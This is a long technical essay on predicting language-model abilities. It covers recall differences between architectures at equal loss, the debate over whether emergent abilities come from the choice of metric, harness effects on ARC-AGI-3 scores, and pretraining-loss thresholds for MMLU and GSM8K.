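Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured how little a difference of this kind affects the overall loss. They trained 17 models of five designs on the Pile and divided the test tokens into two groups. The first group, recall tokens, made up 6.4% of the total. Each one completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text but was uncommon in training, such as a person's surname the second time their full name appears. The second group contained all the other tokens.

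The table shows losses in nats per token for their transformers and for RWKV, a design that, like Mamba, can run with a fixed-size memory.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV | 169 million | 2.45 | 1.74 | 2.51 |
| RWKV | 351 million | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| Transformer | 360 million | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |

The larger RWKV and the transformer differ in loss by about 0.03 nats overall, the same as the gain in the invented example. On recall tokens, RWKV's loss is 0.65 nats higher, so the typical probability of the right token is 26% for RWKV and 50% for the transformer. On all other tokens, RWKV's loss is very slightly lower.

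Scaling would not have improved recall this much. When RWKV roughly doubled in size, its overall loss fell by 0.17 nats and its loss on recall tokens by 0.40. At that rate, scaling the model enough to cut overall loss by a further 0.03 nats would have lowered the loss on recall tokens by about 0.07. Changing the architecture lowered it by eight or nine times as much. A developer who knew only the overall loss would have expected a much smaller improvement in recall than the jump that occurred.

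By the same arithmetic, two models can have exactly equal loss and unequal abilities. If RWKV were 0.044 nats better than the transformer on each of the other tokens, it would make up for its 0.65-nat disadvantage on recall, and their average losses would match. A test of ordinary short questions would mostly draw on the 93.6% of tokens where the models are nearly alike, whereas a phone book consists almost entirely of recall tokens.

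Averaging can also hide errors within a single answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 4B a long string of zeros to copy and compared the perplexity of the correct copy with that of a copy ending in a 1. As the string got longer, the two perplexities converged, mainly because one wrong token counts for less in a longer average.

Even within a recalled passage, some tokens are much harder to predict than others. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer on interleaved number sequences, with a label marking each return to an earlier sequence. The network used separate circuits for the first number after a label, which requires finding the right sequence, and for the numbers after it, which only require continuing that sequence. It learned to find the right sequence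 later than it learned to continue one. Checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, showed a similar gap on a translation task. Most tokens in a recalled passage are therefore easy once the model has found its place, and the overall loss is a very poor measure of whether it can find its place.

### What hybrid architectures have changed

The models that copy poorly have no attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to look directly at earlier tokens. Developers found early on that adding a little attention removes most of this weakness. Arora and colleagues added sparse attention, which connects only selected tokens, to a convolutional model and closed 97.4% of the gap to the transformer.

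Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, ran a cleaner version of the experiment on a small scale. A network with a memory of only 64 numbers made errors on 99.4% of exact retrievals. Adding one layer of attention over the whole input cut the error rate to zero. A single layer can therefore turn near-total failure into success, although the two networks didn't have equal resources, because the attention layer's memory grows with the text.

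Chen and colleagues also surveyed 140 models and found a pattern consistent with the industry moving towards hybrids, which combine a fixed-size memory with some attention. They call this a conjecture and acknowledge that the cost of running models could explain the pattern just as well. A hybrid released today can probably look up a phone number, so the 2023 and 2024 results are now mainly evidence that models with the same loss can have different abilities.

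Most developers' old models are transformers, which are already strong at recall. For these developers, a new architecture is more likely to bring surprises where transformers are weak, such as in keeping track of something that changes many times. Jelassi and colleagues cite work in which LSTMs easily learned to follow a simple value through a long sequence, while transformers failed on sequences unlike those they had trained on. Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason, which is that a transformer performs a fixed number of layers of computation per token. If a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number is enough for some tasks that need many steps in order. A model that writes out its intermediate steps escapes this limit, so the advantage of a new design should be largest when the model answers without them.

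Chen and colleagues' hybrid solved a task that combined exact retrieval with this kind of tracking, and did so with every seed (the random number that sets a run's starting weights and, usually, its data order). No other design met their standard for success, but one run of a purely recurrent network solved the task. The experiment therefore shows that the hybrid learned the task more reliably, but it doesn't establish that the other designs can't learn it.

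### Memorisation and reasoning

Two other kinds of architecture seem to change the balance between knowing facts and working things out.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore hold many more parameters than an ordinary "dense" model that uses the same computation per token. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) trained both kinds on 65 billion tokens. At equal total parameters, the mixture-of-experts models roughly matched the dense ones on questions about world knowledge but did worse on common sense and mathematics. Likewise, in experiments with artificial tasks, adding experts helped a model memorise a large phone book during training. It did not help a model find the shortest path through a random graph, although making a dense model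 wider did.

These models were matched by number of parameters rather than by loss, so they don't directly test whether models with the same loss have the same abilities. Still, if loss alone determined ability, a mixture-of-experts model should have either matched its dense counterpart on both kinds of question or fallen behind on both, depending on its loss. Instead it matched on facts and did worse on mathematics, which suggests that the architecture had an effect separate from loss.

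Looped transformers seem to shift the balance from storing facts towards reasoning. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes them as applying the same block of layers repeatedly, so the number of computation steps doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A looped model can therefore do more steps before each token without gaining room to store more facts. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that such models reason better than expected from their perplexity, and that their loops can in theory imitate written chains of thought.

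Related evidence comes from stacking, a training method that starts with a shallow model and deepens it by copying layers. A 2024 study by Saunshi and others found that stacking changed how perplexity translates into accuracy, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention it as an exception to their own result. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* reports a hypothesis that stacking works because the copied layers make the network resemble a looped one. This explanation is plausible but less well established than the recall results, where both the mechanism and the affected tokens are known.

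### A check at equal loss

A developer can test whether a new architecture follows the old curve before training it at full size. The old and new architectures need the same training text and tokenizer, because changing the text can move the curve about ten times as far as changing the architecture. If the next model will also use new data, the developer should test that change separately.

The models must then be compared at equal loss. In the invented example, the way that takes the least compute is to compare the finished old model with a checkpoint of the new model saved when its loss was 2.00. However, engineers usually lower the learning rate at the end of training, which reduces the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run comes before that step. Lourie and colleagues solved this problem by branching off from saved checkpoints and training each for 25% more steps while lowering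 the learning rate. Several such checkpoints give a curve for each architecture, which is more informative than one pair of models.

The tests should include the tasks on which architectures have differed before, with a standard multiple-choice test for comparison:

| Test | What to vary | What a gap at equal loss suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on recall tokens and on all others | How common the repeated pair was in training | A difference in recall that the average hides |
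| Phone-book lookup | Number of entries | Trouble finding one fact in a long input |
| Copying a passage | Length, and whether the words are shuffled | A limit on how much exact text the model retains |
| Lookup with the question before or after the text | Position of the question | A memory limit, if only the second version fails |
| Following a value through repeated updates | Number of updates | A difference in tracking change |
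| Shortest path in a graph, or word problems | Number of steps | A difference in multi-step reasoning |

The fourth test helps show why fixed-memory models fail. In *Repeat After Me*, they did well when the question came before the text, because they could ignore everything that didn't match it. When the question came after the text, they did badly on longer inputs because they had to remember the whole text.

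Small models will score zero on some of these tests whatever their architecture, so the developer needs short, easy versions and should record the loss on the answer as well as accuracy. Training each architecture with two or three seeds also helps, because models that differ only in their seed can differ in ability. A gap between architectures matters only if it is clearly larger than the gap between seeds.

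If the two designs follow the same curves, the developer can reasonably treat the new model as the old architecture trained with 2.7 times the compute, at least for abilities that draw on the skills tested. If the curves differ on one test, the developer can no longer use the loss to predict performance on tasks that depend on that skill. For example, a design that is unusually good at tracking changes might do much better than expected at following the state of a program, which is part of finding software vulnerabilities. The developer would then have to test that ability directly on the new model.

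## Checking whether a jump comes from the metric

When a developer tests the new model directly, it may score far above the old one on some task. Its ability may have jumped, or the scoring rule could be making gradual improvement look sudden, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

### How exact matching makes a smooth change look abrupt

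Suppose the correct answer to a question is $n$ tokens long and a model gets credit only for a perfect answer. The model's chance of producing it is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token in turn. If $\ell$ is the answer loss, then

$$P(\text{exact match}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i = e^{-n\ell}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that $\ell$ falls as a power law in model size, so halving $\ell$ always requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor. They also treat errors on different tokens as independent, which they acknowledge is untrue. The formula holds without independence if $\ell$ is the loss on the correct answer, because each token's probability is then conditioned on the earlier tokens. However, the model must sample each token from its predicted probabilities, and only one string can count as correct.

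| Answer loss per token | 1 token right | All 5 right | All 50 right | Expected wrong tokens out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 61% | 8% | 0.0% | 20 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 0.0% | 11 |
| 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.2% | 6 |
| 0.063 | 94% | 73% | 4% | 3 |
| 0.031 | 97% | 86% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.016 | 98% | 92% | 46% | 0.8 |

The score for 50-token answers stays near zero while answer loss halves three times, then climbs to 46% over the next three halvings. The expected number of wrong tokens, about $n(1-e^{-\ell})$, falls steadily throughout. Someone who saw only the exact-match column would think the ability appeared near the bottom of the table.

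Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. A model gets full credit for a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and none otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% changes the score on that question from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24. The score on a whole test jumps only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size.

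### Re-scored arithmetic, BIG-bench and image networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways, first by re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic. They gave four models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, with two solved examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement looked smooth. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

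This is good evidence that the smaller models were already getting part of each answer right. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because there were only four models and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A sudden change between those two could look smooth on a chart with so few points.

The second test used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks with 39 preferred metrics. To find possible jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the total change in score across a family of models by the typical change from one size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible jumps. A list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand included only 4 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench results use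 those two metrics, since common metrics will appear often in any list. More convincingly, when Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grades had jumped and used the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some apparent jumps may be due to chance, because researchers can search so many combinations of task, metric and model family. The paper lists at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Those figures multiply to roughly 88,000 combinations, not the million or so that the paper reports.

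For the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score rose sharply. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but appeared to jump when a set of images counted only if every image in it was classified correctly. A convolutional network (the standard older design for images) did the same with handwritten digits. These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

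The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a Stanford HAI article from his own university, saying that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". That prediction doesn't follow from re-scoring existing models.

### Tests too small to detect rare successes

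A score of zero can also mean that the test was too small. If a model's true success rate is $p$ and the test has $N$ questions, the chance that it gets none right is $(1-p)^N$. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will get none right on a 100-question test 37% of the time. After a score of zero, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/N$, or 3% in this case. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, all the GPT-3 models they tested, even the smallest, had above-chance accuracy.

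*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured much lower success rates by letting a model try each question up to 100,000 times, until it had succeeded once or twice. The models had 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Success rates on the order of 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, rose steadily with model size. One of the tasks was Emoji Movie, which researchers often cite as an emergent ability.

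They fitted a curve of the same form as the exact-match formula, $P = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$, where $N$ is now the number of parameters. On a programming test, they fitted the curve to the smaller models and predicted a success rate of 5.99% for the largest one, which matched the measured rate. Their other forecasts were less accurate. On Emoji Movie, for example, they predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%.

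Better measurement didn't make every task predictable. In a set of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt, performance on five improved faster with model size than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They proved that multi-step reasoning wouldn't cause it if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits performance on the whole chain. They suggest that a network contains several ways of solving a task and that a better one takes over as the network grows. This explanation remains tentative because they describe their check of it as superficial and each task had only 20 questions.

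### What a gain of 0.03 nats does to a 100-token answer

Suppose one step in finding a software vulnerability requires an exact 100-token answer, and the old model in the invented example gets it right 1% of the time. Then $n\ell = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so the answer loss is about 0.046 nats per token, and the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 95.5%. This loss is far below the model's pretraining loss of 2.00 because the problem largely determines each token of the answer.

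The new model's success rate depends on how answer loss responds to the new architecture. If answer loss falls by a fraction $f$, or by an absolute amount $\Delta$, then

$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{old}}^{\,1-f} \qquad \text{or} \qquad P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{old}}\,e^{n\Delta}$$

| Change in answer loss | New answer loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 1% |
| Falls by 10% | 0.041 | 1.6% |
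| Falls by 16.4% | 0.038 | 2.1% |
| Falls by 49% | 0.024 | 9% |
| Falls by 0.03 nats on every token | 0.016 | 20% |

The 10% and 16.4% rows show the fall in reducible loss calculated with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and with the re-fit, respectively. If answer loss falls in the same proportion, the success rate at most about doubles, and most tests would not detect the change. If the loss on every answer token falls by the full 0.03 nats, the success rate rises twentyfold. But that would cut answer loss by 65%, far more than the 10% or 16.4% fall in reducible loss.

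When Arora and colleagues compared RWKV with a transformer, overall loss differed by about 0.03 nats, but the transformer's loss on recall tokens was 49% lower. That reduction would raise the success rate in this example from 1% to 9%. The transformer's loss on all other tokens was no better, which would leave the rate at 1%. Two tasks can therefore respond very differently to the same gain in average loss, so the developer has to measure answer loss on the task itself.

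The formula is unreliable when many different texts would be correct, as with most programs or written reasoning. It also needs changes for agents that work through many steps, because they can sometimes notice and undo a mistake.

### When the model doesn't sample at random

People often run models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or with top-k sampling, which draws from the $k$ most probable tokens. Under either method, the correct token's rank matters as well as its probability. A correct token with a probability of 28% might rank first or third, and greedy decoding succeeds only if it ranks first.

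Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often the correct token ranks among the top $k$, a share they call $\text{RBP}_k$. They tested 24 models from four families on four collections of text. With $S$ for model size, the results fit

$$-\ln(\text{RBP}_k) \propto S^{-\alpha}$$

for values of $k$ from 1 to about 100, about as well as ordinary scaling laws fit loss. The pattern broke down when $k$ approached the size of the whole vocabulary. If positions are independent, the chance that all $n$ correct tokens rank in the top $k$ is $(\text{RBP}_k)^n$. This has the same shape as exact match, so a smooth improvement in ranking can also look like a sudden gain on long answers.

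That probability is the success rate for greedy decoding, but only an upper limit on it for top-k sampling, because the model still has to draw the correct token from the $k$ candidates. Yue and colleagues measured ranks in general text, so a developer would need to check that ranks improve as smoothly on the answers to a particular task.

On a single question, accuracy can change more abruptly with greedy decoding than with random sampling. If a model is certain of every token in an answer except one, and gives the correct token 49% and a wrong one 51%, random sampling succeeds about half the time but greedy decoding always fails. A slight improvement that reverses the two percentages makes greedy decoding succeed every time.

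### Objections to the metric explanation

Wei has argued that the original reports of emergence were sound because only the right answer matters in arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Hu and colleagues object that a smoother metric doesn't explain the sudden rise in exact matches, which are what evaluators care about. Exact correctness also matters in many dangerous tasks, since an attack program with one wrong token may do nothing. If success on such a task goes from 1% to 60%, the risk has changed even if the answer loss fell smoothly, and re-scoring only helps to show whether anyone could have predicted the change.

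Even that is doubtful when researchers choose the continuous metric afterwards. We can easily give partial credit in arithmetic because we know what each digit should be. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares learning a task to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. As the height the athlete can jump improves gradually, the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. But many real tasks require several things to go right in sequence, and we may not know how to break a task into simpler parts until we have solved it. Barak concludes that even if we could perfectly forecast a model's loss, we might not know which tasks it could do that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or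 when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

A developer who has a correct solution can avoid part of this problem by measuring the probability the model gives to the whole solution, without dividing the task into parts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this with 128 school word problems and 128 competition mathematics problems. The relationship between these probabilities and the share of problems solved was so stable that they could estimate its constants from models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. But their forecasts of the largest model's success were about as accurate as forecasts from compute alone. This method suits tests built around known software vulnerabilities, but it can't be used for vulnerabilities nobody has found.

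Changing the metric doesn't seem to remove every jump. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that some remain with continuous metrics and single-step predictions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites later studies that found sharp changes in continuous metrics.

### One model with two very different scores

The program around a model can affect its score as much as the metric does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the model must work out the rules and the goal itself. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for it on the same day.

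The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the program that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

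| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores also come from different effort settings, maximum for 62.7% and high for 99.9%. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. Anyone who saw only the Standard column would think Astra needed a lot of reasoning to play well.

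TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that news coverage, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large rise. Sol would probably have scored higher with better memory too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the benchmark's easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI is reporting on its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show a similar pattern.

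A harness alone can produce an apparent jump from zero. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by a team at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

The scoring formula is also nonlinear. If a typical successful human finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the score for that level is

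$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

*VISTA* (2026) gives this formula for the official scoring program. The formula printed in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, but the paper's text limits each level to 115%, which matches the version above. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring makes the curve steeper, but far less than requiring 100 correct tokens in a row does.

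The score jumps more sharply when a model starts finishing a level, because an unfinished level scores zero. In official runs, the foundation stops a model after it takes five times as many actions as a human. A model could improve from needing twenty times as many actions as a human to needing six times as many and still score zero, then score 4% once it needed only five times as many. Later levels also count for more, so a model that finishes only the first two levels of a five-level game can score at most 20%.

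Squaring probably explains little of the gap between Astra's two scores. ARC Prize reports that once leading models figure out a game, they generally need about as many actions as people do. So Astra probably lost most of the missing points with the Standard harness on levels it didn't finish. Better memory seems to have helped it finish them, which means the model and harness can really do more together, but the model itself was the same.

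### Four checks before calling a rise a jump

A developer who sees a sudden rise can check it in the following order.

1. **Re-score both models with a continuous metric.** For exact answers, this can be answer loss. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* proposes a stricter version of the check, in which researchers fit the continuous score for models below the threshold, predict where the ordinary score will rise, and compare the prediction with what happens. That 2026 paper would count a break in the continuous score itself as evidence of a real discontinuity. For multiple-choice tests, the developer should also record the probabilities of the wrong options. As Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out, a model can give more probability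 to the correct option and still choose a wrong one.

2. **Enlarge the test.** To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% success rate from 1.6% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs nearly 6,000 independent attempts from each model. About 40 are enough to distinguish 1% from 20%. New questions are better than repeated attempts at a few old ones, because the old ones may be unusually easy or hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating questions by difficulty and varying the prompts, in case the rise comes from one kind of question or one wording.

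3. **Hold the harness fixed.** Both models need the same tools, memory, number of attempts and reasoning effort. If the new model comes with a new harness, the developer should run both models in both harnesses. The four scores show how much of the rise comes from the model, how much from the harness, and whether the new model benefits more from the new harness than the old one does.

4. **Compare the scores with chance.** Chance can be above zero on open questions as well as on multiple-choice ones. On the GSM8K word problems, always giving the most common answer from the training set scores 2.6%, according to *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). A model that rises from 0% to 2% there may only have learned what a typical answer looks like. Small tests make chance harder to rule out. With 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses will often score anywhere from 17%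 to 33%, so a rise from 25% to 32% is weak evidence of any new ability.

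## Finding thresholds in pretraining loss

A sudden rise that remains after those four checks may be due to a loss threshold. The main evidence for such thresholds comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, trained more than 30 language models for the paper.

### Twelve tasks plotted against loss

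All the models had the same tokenizer, the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and an architecture close to Meta's LLaMA. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The two smaller ones were trained on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. About every 43 billion tokens, the researchers saved a checkpoint, tested it on 12 tasks and plotted its scores against its training loss. Training loss is a reasonable estimate of loss on held-out text because the models saw most documents only once.

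The numbers in the table are Pearson correlations between score and loss, where −1 would mean a perfectly straight line.

| Kind of task | English test | Chinese test | Behaviour as loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA (−0.994) | NLPCC-KBQA (−0.982) | Improves from the start |
| Choosing how a passage continues | HellaSwag (−0.994) | ClozeT (−0.985) | Improves from the start |
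| Reading comprehension | RACE (−0.963) | C3 (−0.993) | Improves from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande (−0.988) | CLUEWSC (−0.972) | Improves from the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU (−0.903) | C-Eval (−0.884) | At chance until about 2.2 |
| School word problems | GSM8K (−0.874) | GSM8K-Chinese (−0.829) | At chance until about 2.2 |

Checkpoints of all three sizes followed the same curve of score against loss on each task. When the researchers plotted the scores against compute instead, the curves for the three sizes separated on most tasks. So for this one architecture and body of text, loss predicted ability better than compute did.

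Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each completed its own learning-rate schedule, so the comparison didn't rely on checkpoints from the middle of a run. These models again fell largely on shared curves, but all stayed near chance on the four threshold tasks. The evidence for the loss threshold of 2.2 therefore comes from the three long runs. The largest of the 28 smaller runs used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla still scored near chance on MMLU at around 10²² FLOP.

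Du and colleagues could confirm only part of this with public models. LLaMA's checkpoints were not public, so they relied on published charts. Points from four LLaMA models mostly fell on one curve, although the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller ones at equal loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the charts caused this discrepancy. Pythia's models also shared curves, but even the largest performed at chance on MMLU and GSM8K.

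*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* provides a better check. Snell, Wallace and colleagues tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open copy of LLaMA, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K again stayed near chance and then rose, and models of different sizes with the same loss scored about equally well.

### Defining emergence by loss

Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. This is Wei and colleagues' definition with loss in place of size. If we rescale the score so that chance is 0, it depends on loss $L$ as follows:

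$$S(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the loss threshold, and $f$ increases as loss falls. To recover a threshold in model size, they use a scaling law for a fixed amount of training text:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $L_\infty$ is the loss that an unlimited model would reach on that much text, and researchers fit $N_0$ and $\alpha$. Setting $L(N)$ equal to $\eta$ and solving for $N$ gives the size at which the ability appears:

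$$N_{\text{threshold}} = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

This size is very sensitive to the threshold when $\eta$ is close to $L_\infty$. With $\alpha = 0.35$, a task needs a model about 2.8 times as large if its threshold is 0.07 nats above $L_\infty$ instead of 0.10. If $\eta$ is below $L_\infty$, no model is large enough, and the developer needs more text or a better method.

The formula explains how a smooth scaling law can produce abilities that only large models have. It doesn't determine how fast $f$ rises, so an ability can be emergent in this sense and still improve slowly.

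### What counts as chance on a continuous metric

To answer the argument that emergence comes from the metric, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval in two ways. The probability given to the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The other metric was a Brier score that covers every option, not just the correct one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{4}(y_{ij} - p_{ij})^2$$

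$M$ is the number of questions, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower values are better.

The Brier score was already improving before the models reached the threshold, but this may not support the metric explanation, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning to answer any question. A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. One that always gives each option 25% scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. Moving from 1.5 to 0.75 only requires learning that each letter is correct equally often. At losses above 2.2, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75.

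In an appendix, Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four BIG-bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear by using the Brier score, where lower is better. They suspect that those scores had been divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's 0.25 on a test of Swahili proverbs would otherwise be implausibly good. If so, random guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest model would beat it. The smaller models would have been worse than chance and improving smoothly towards it. This is plausible, but it depends on Du and colleagues being right about how the scores were calculated.

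The appendix also responds to a 2023 study by Xia and others, which found that the perplexity of the correct option fell smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. But in that study's data, the perplexity of the wrong options fell too, and the two began to diverge only at the end of training.

The argument about chance is sound, but a poor Brier score doesn't prove that a model knows nothing. A model that always assigns 100% probability to one option and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2, worse than guessing. The case for a threshold on MMLU is strong because accuracy and the probability of the correct option were also at chance. Snell and colleagues found emergence on MMLU when they measured the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that MMLU results still split into two clusters on a continuous metric.

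### A bend, not a step

Du and colleagues report that performance "gradually climbs" once loss falls below 2.2. The threshold is the loss at which a flat score starts to rise, rather than one at which it jumps.

Snell and colleagues use the simplest formula for a bend. If $b$ is the score at chance and $s$ is the slope,

$$\text{score} = b + s\,\max(\eta - L,\ 0)$$

They chose this shape to locate the start of the rise, not to forecast scores far beyond it, but it also shows how much a small drop in loss can raise the score. Suppose a new architecture lowers loss by $\Delta L$. If the old model's loss was already below the threshold, the score rises by $s\,\Delta L$. If the drop crosses the threshold, only the part below it counts, so the score rises by less. A drop that crosses the threshold therefore never raises the score more than an equal drop entirely below it.

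We can estimate a slope from compute, since Du and colleagues don't fit one to their curves. The Gopher models' MMLU scores rose from about 25% at 10²² FLOP to 60% at 5 × 10²³, or about 21 points for each tenfold increase in compute. With the re-fitted scaling law, a drop in loss from 2.20 to 2.17 is equivalent to about 1.6 times the compute, which would raise the score by about 4 points, from 25% to 29%. In the invented example, the drop from 2.00 to 1.97 is equivalent to 2.7 times the compute, so the same slope gives about 9 points if the bend is exactly at 2.00, and fewer if the bend is at a lower loss.

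This estimate is rough because it takes the slope from one family of models and the scaling law from another. Still, measured results at other points on the slope are similar. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.5 points with a calculated loss 0.03 lower, and DeepSeek's mHC model gained 4.4 points from a 0.021 drop in loss. A rise of 4 to 9 points would be easy to detect on MMLU's 14,042 test questions, where the sampling error for a model scoring near chance is about 0.4 points. The new model would still answer about two-thirds of the questions wrong.

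The average might still hide sudden jumps. Wei and colleagues divided MMLU's 57 subjects into four groups and found that the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models had gained most in social science and the humanities and least in science and mathematics. If the model learned each subject, or each question, abruptly but at a slightly different loss, the overall score would still climb gradually. The results therefore rule out a single jump for the whole exam, but not sudden changes in individual skills.

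A developer also can't directly compare its own model's loss with the threshold of 2.2, because that value depends on Du and colleagues' text and tokenizer. A model with a loss of 2.00 on another developer's text could be on either side of the threshold. Measuring every model's loss on the same held-out text doesn't solve the problem either. Snell and colleagues did this for two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text, and the second version began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

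### Multiple-choice format as an explanation for MMLU

A standard MMLU prompt lists four lettered options and asks the model to pick one. A model might have learned a fact but be unable to match it to the right letter. The bend at a loss of 2.2 could therefore mark the point where models learn to answer lettered questions, and their knowledge could have been growing steadily all along.

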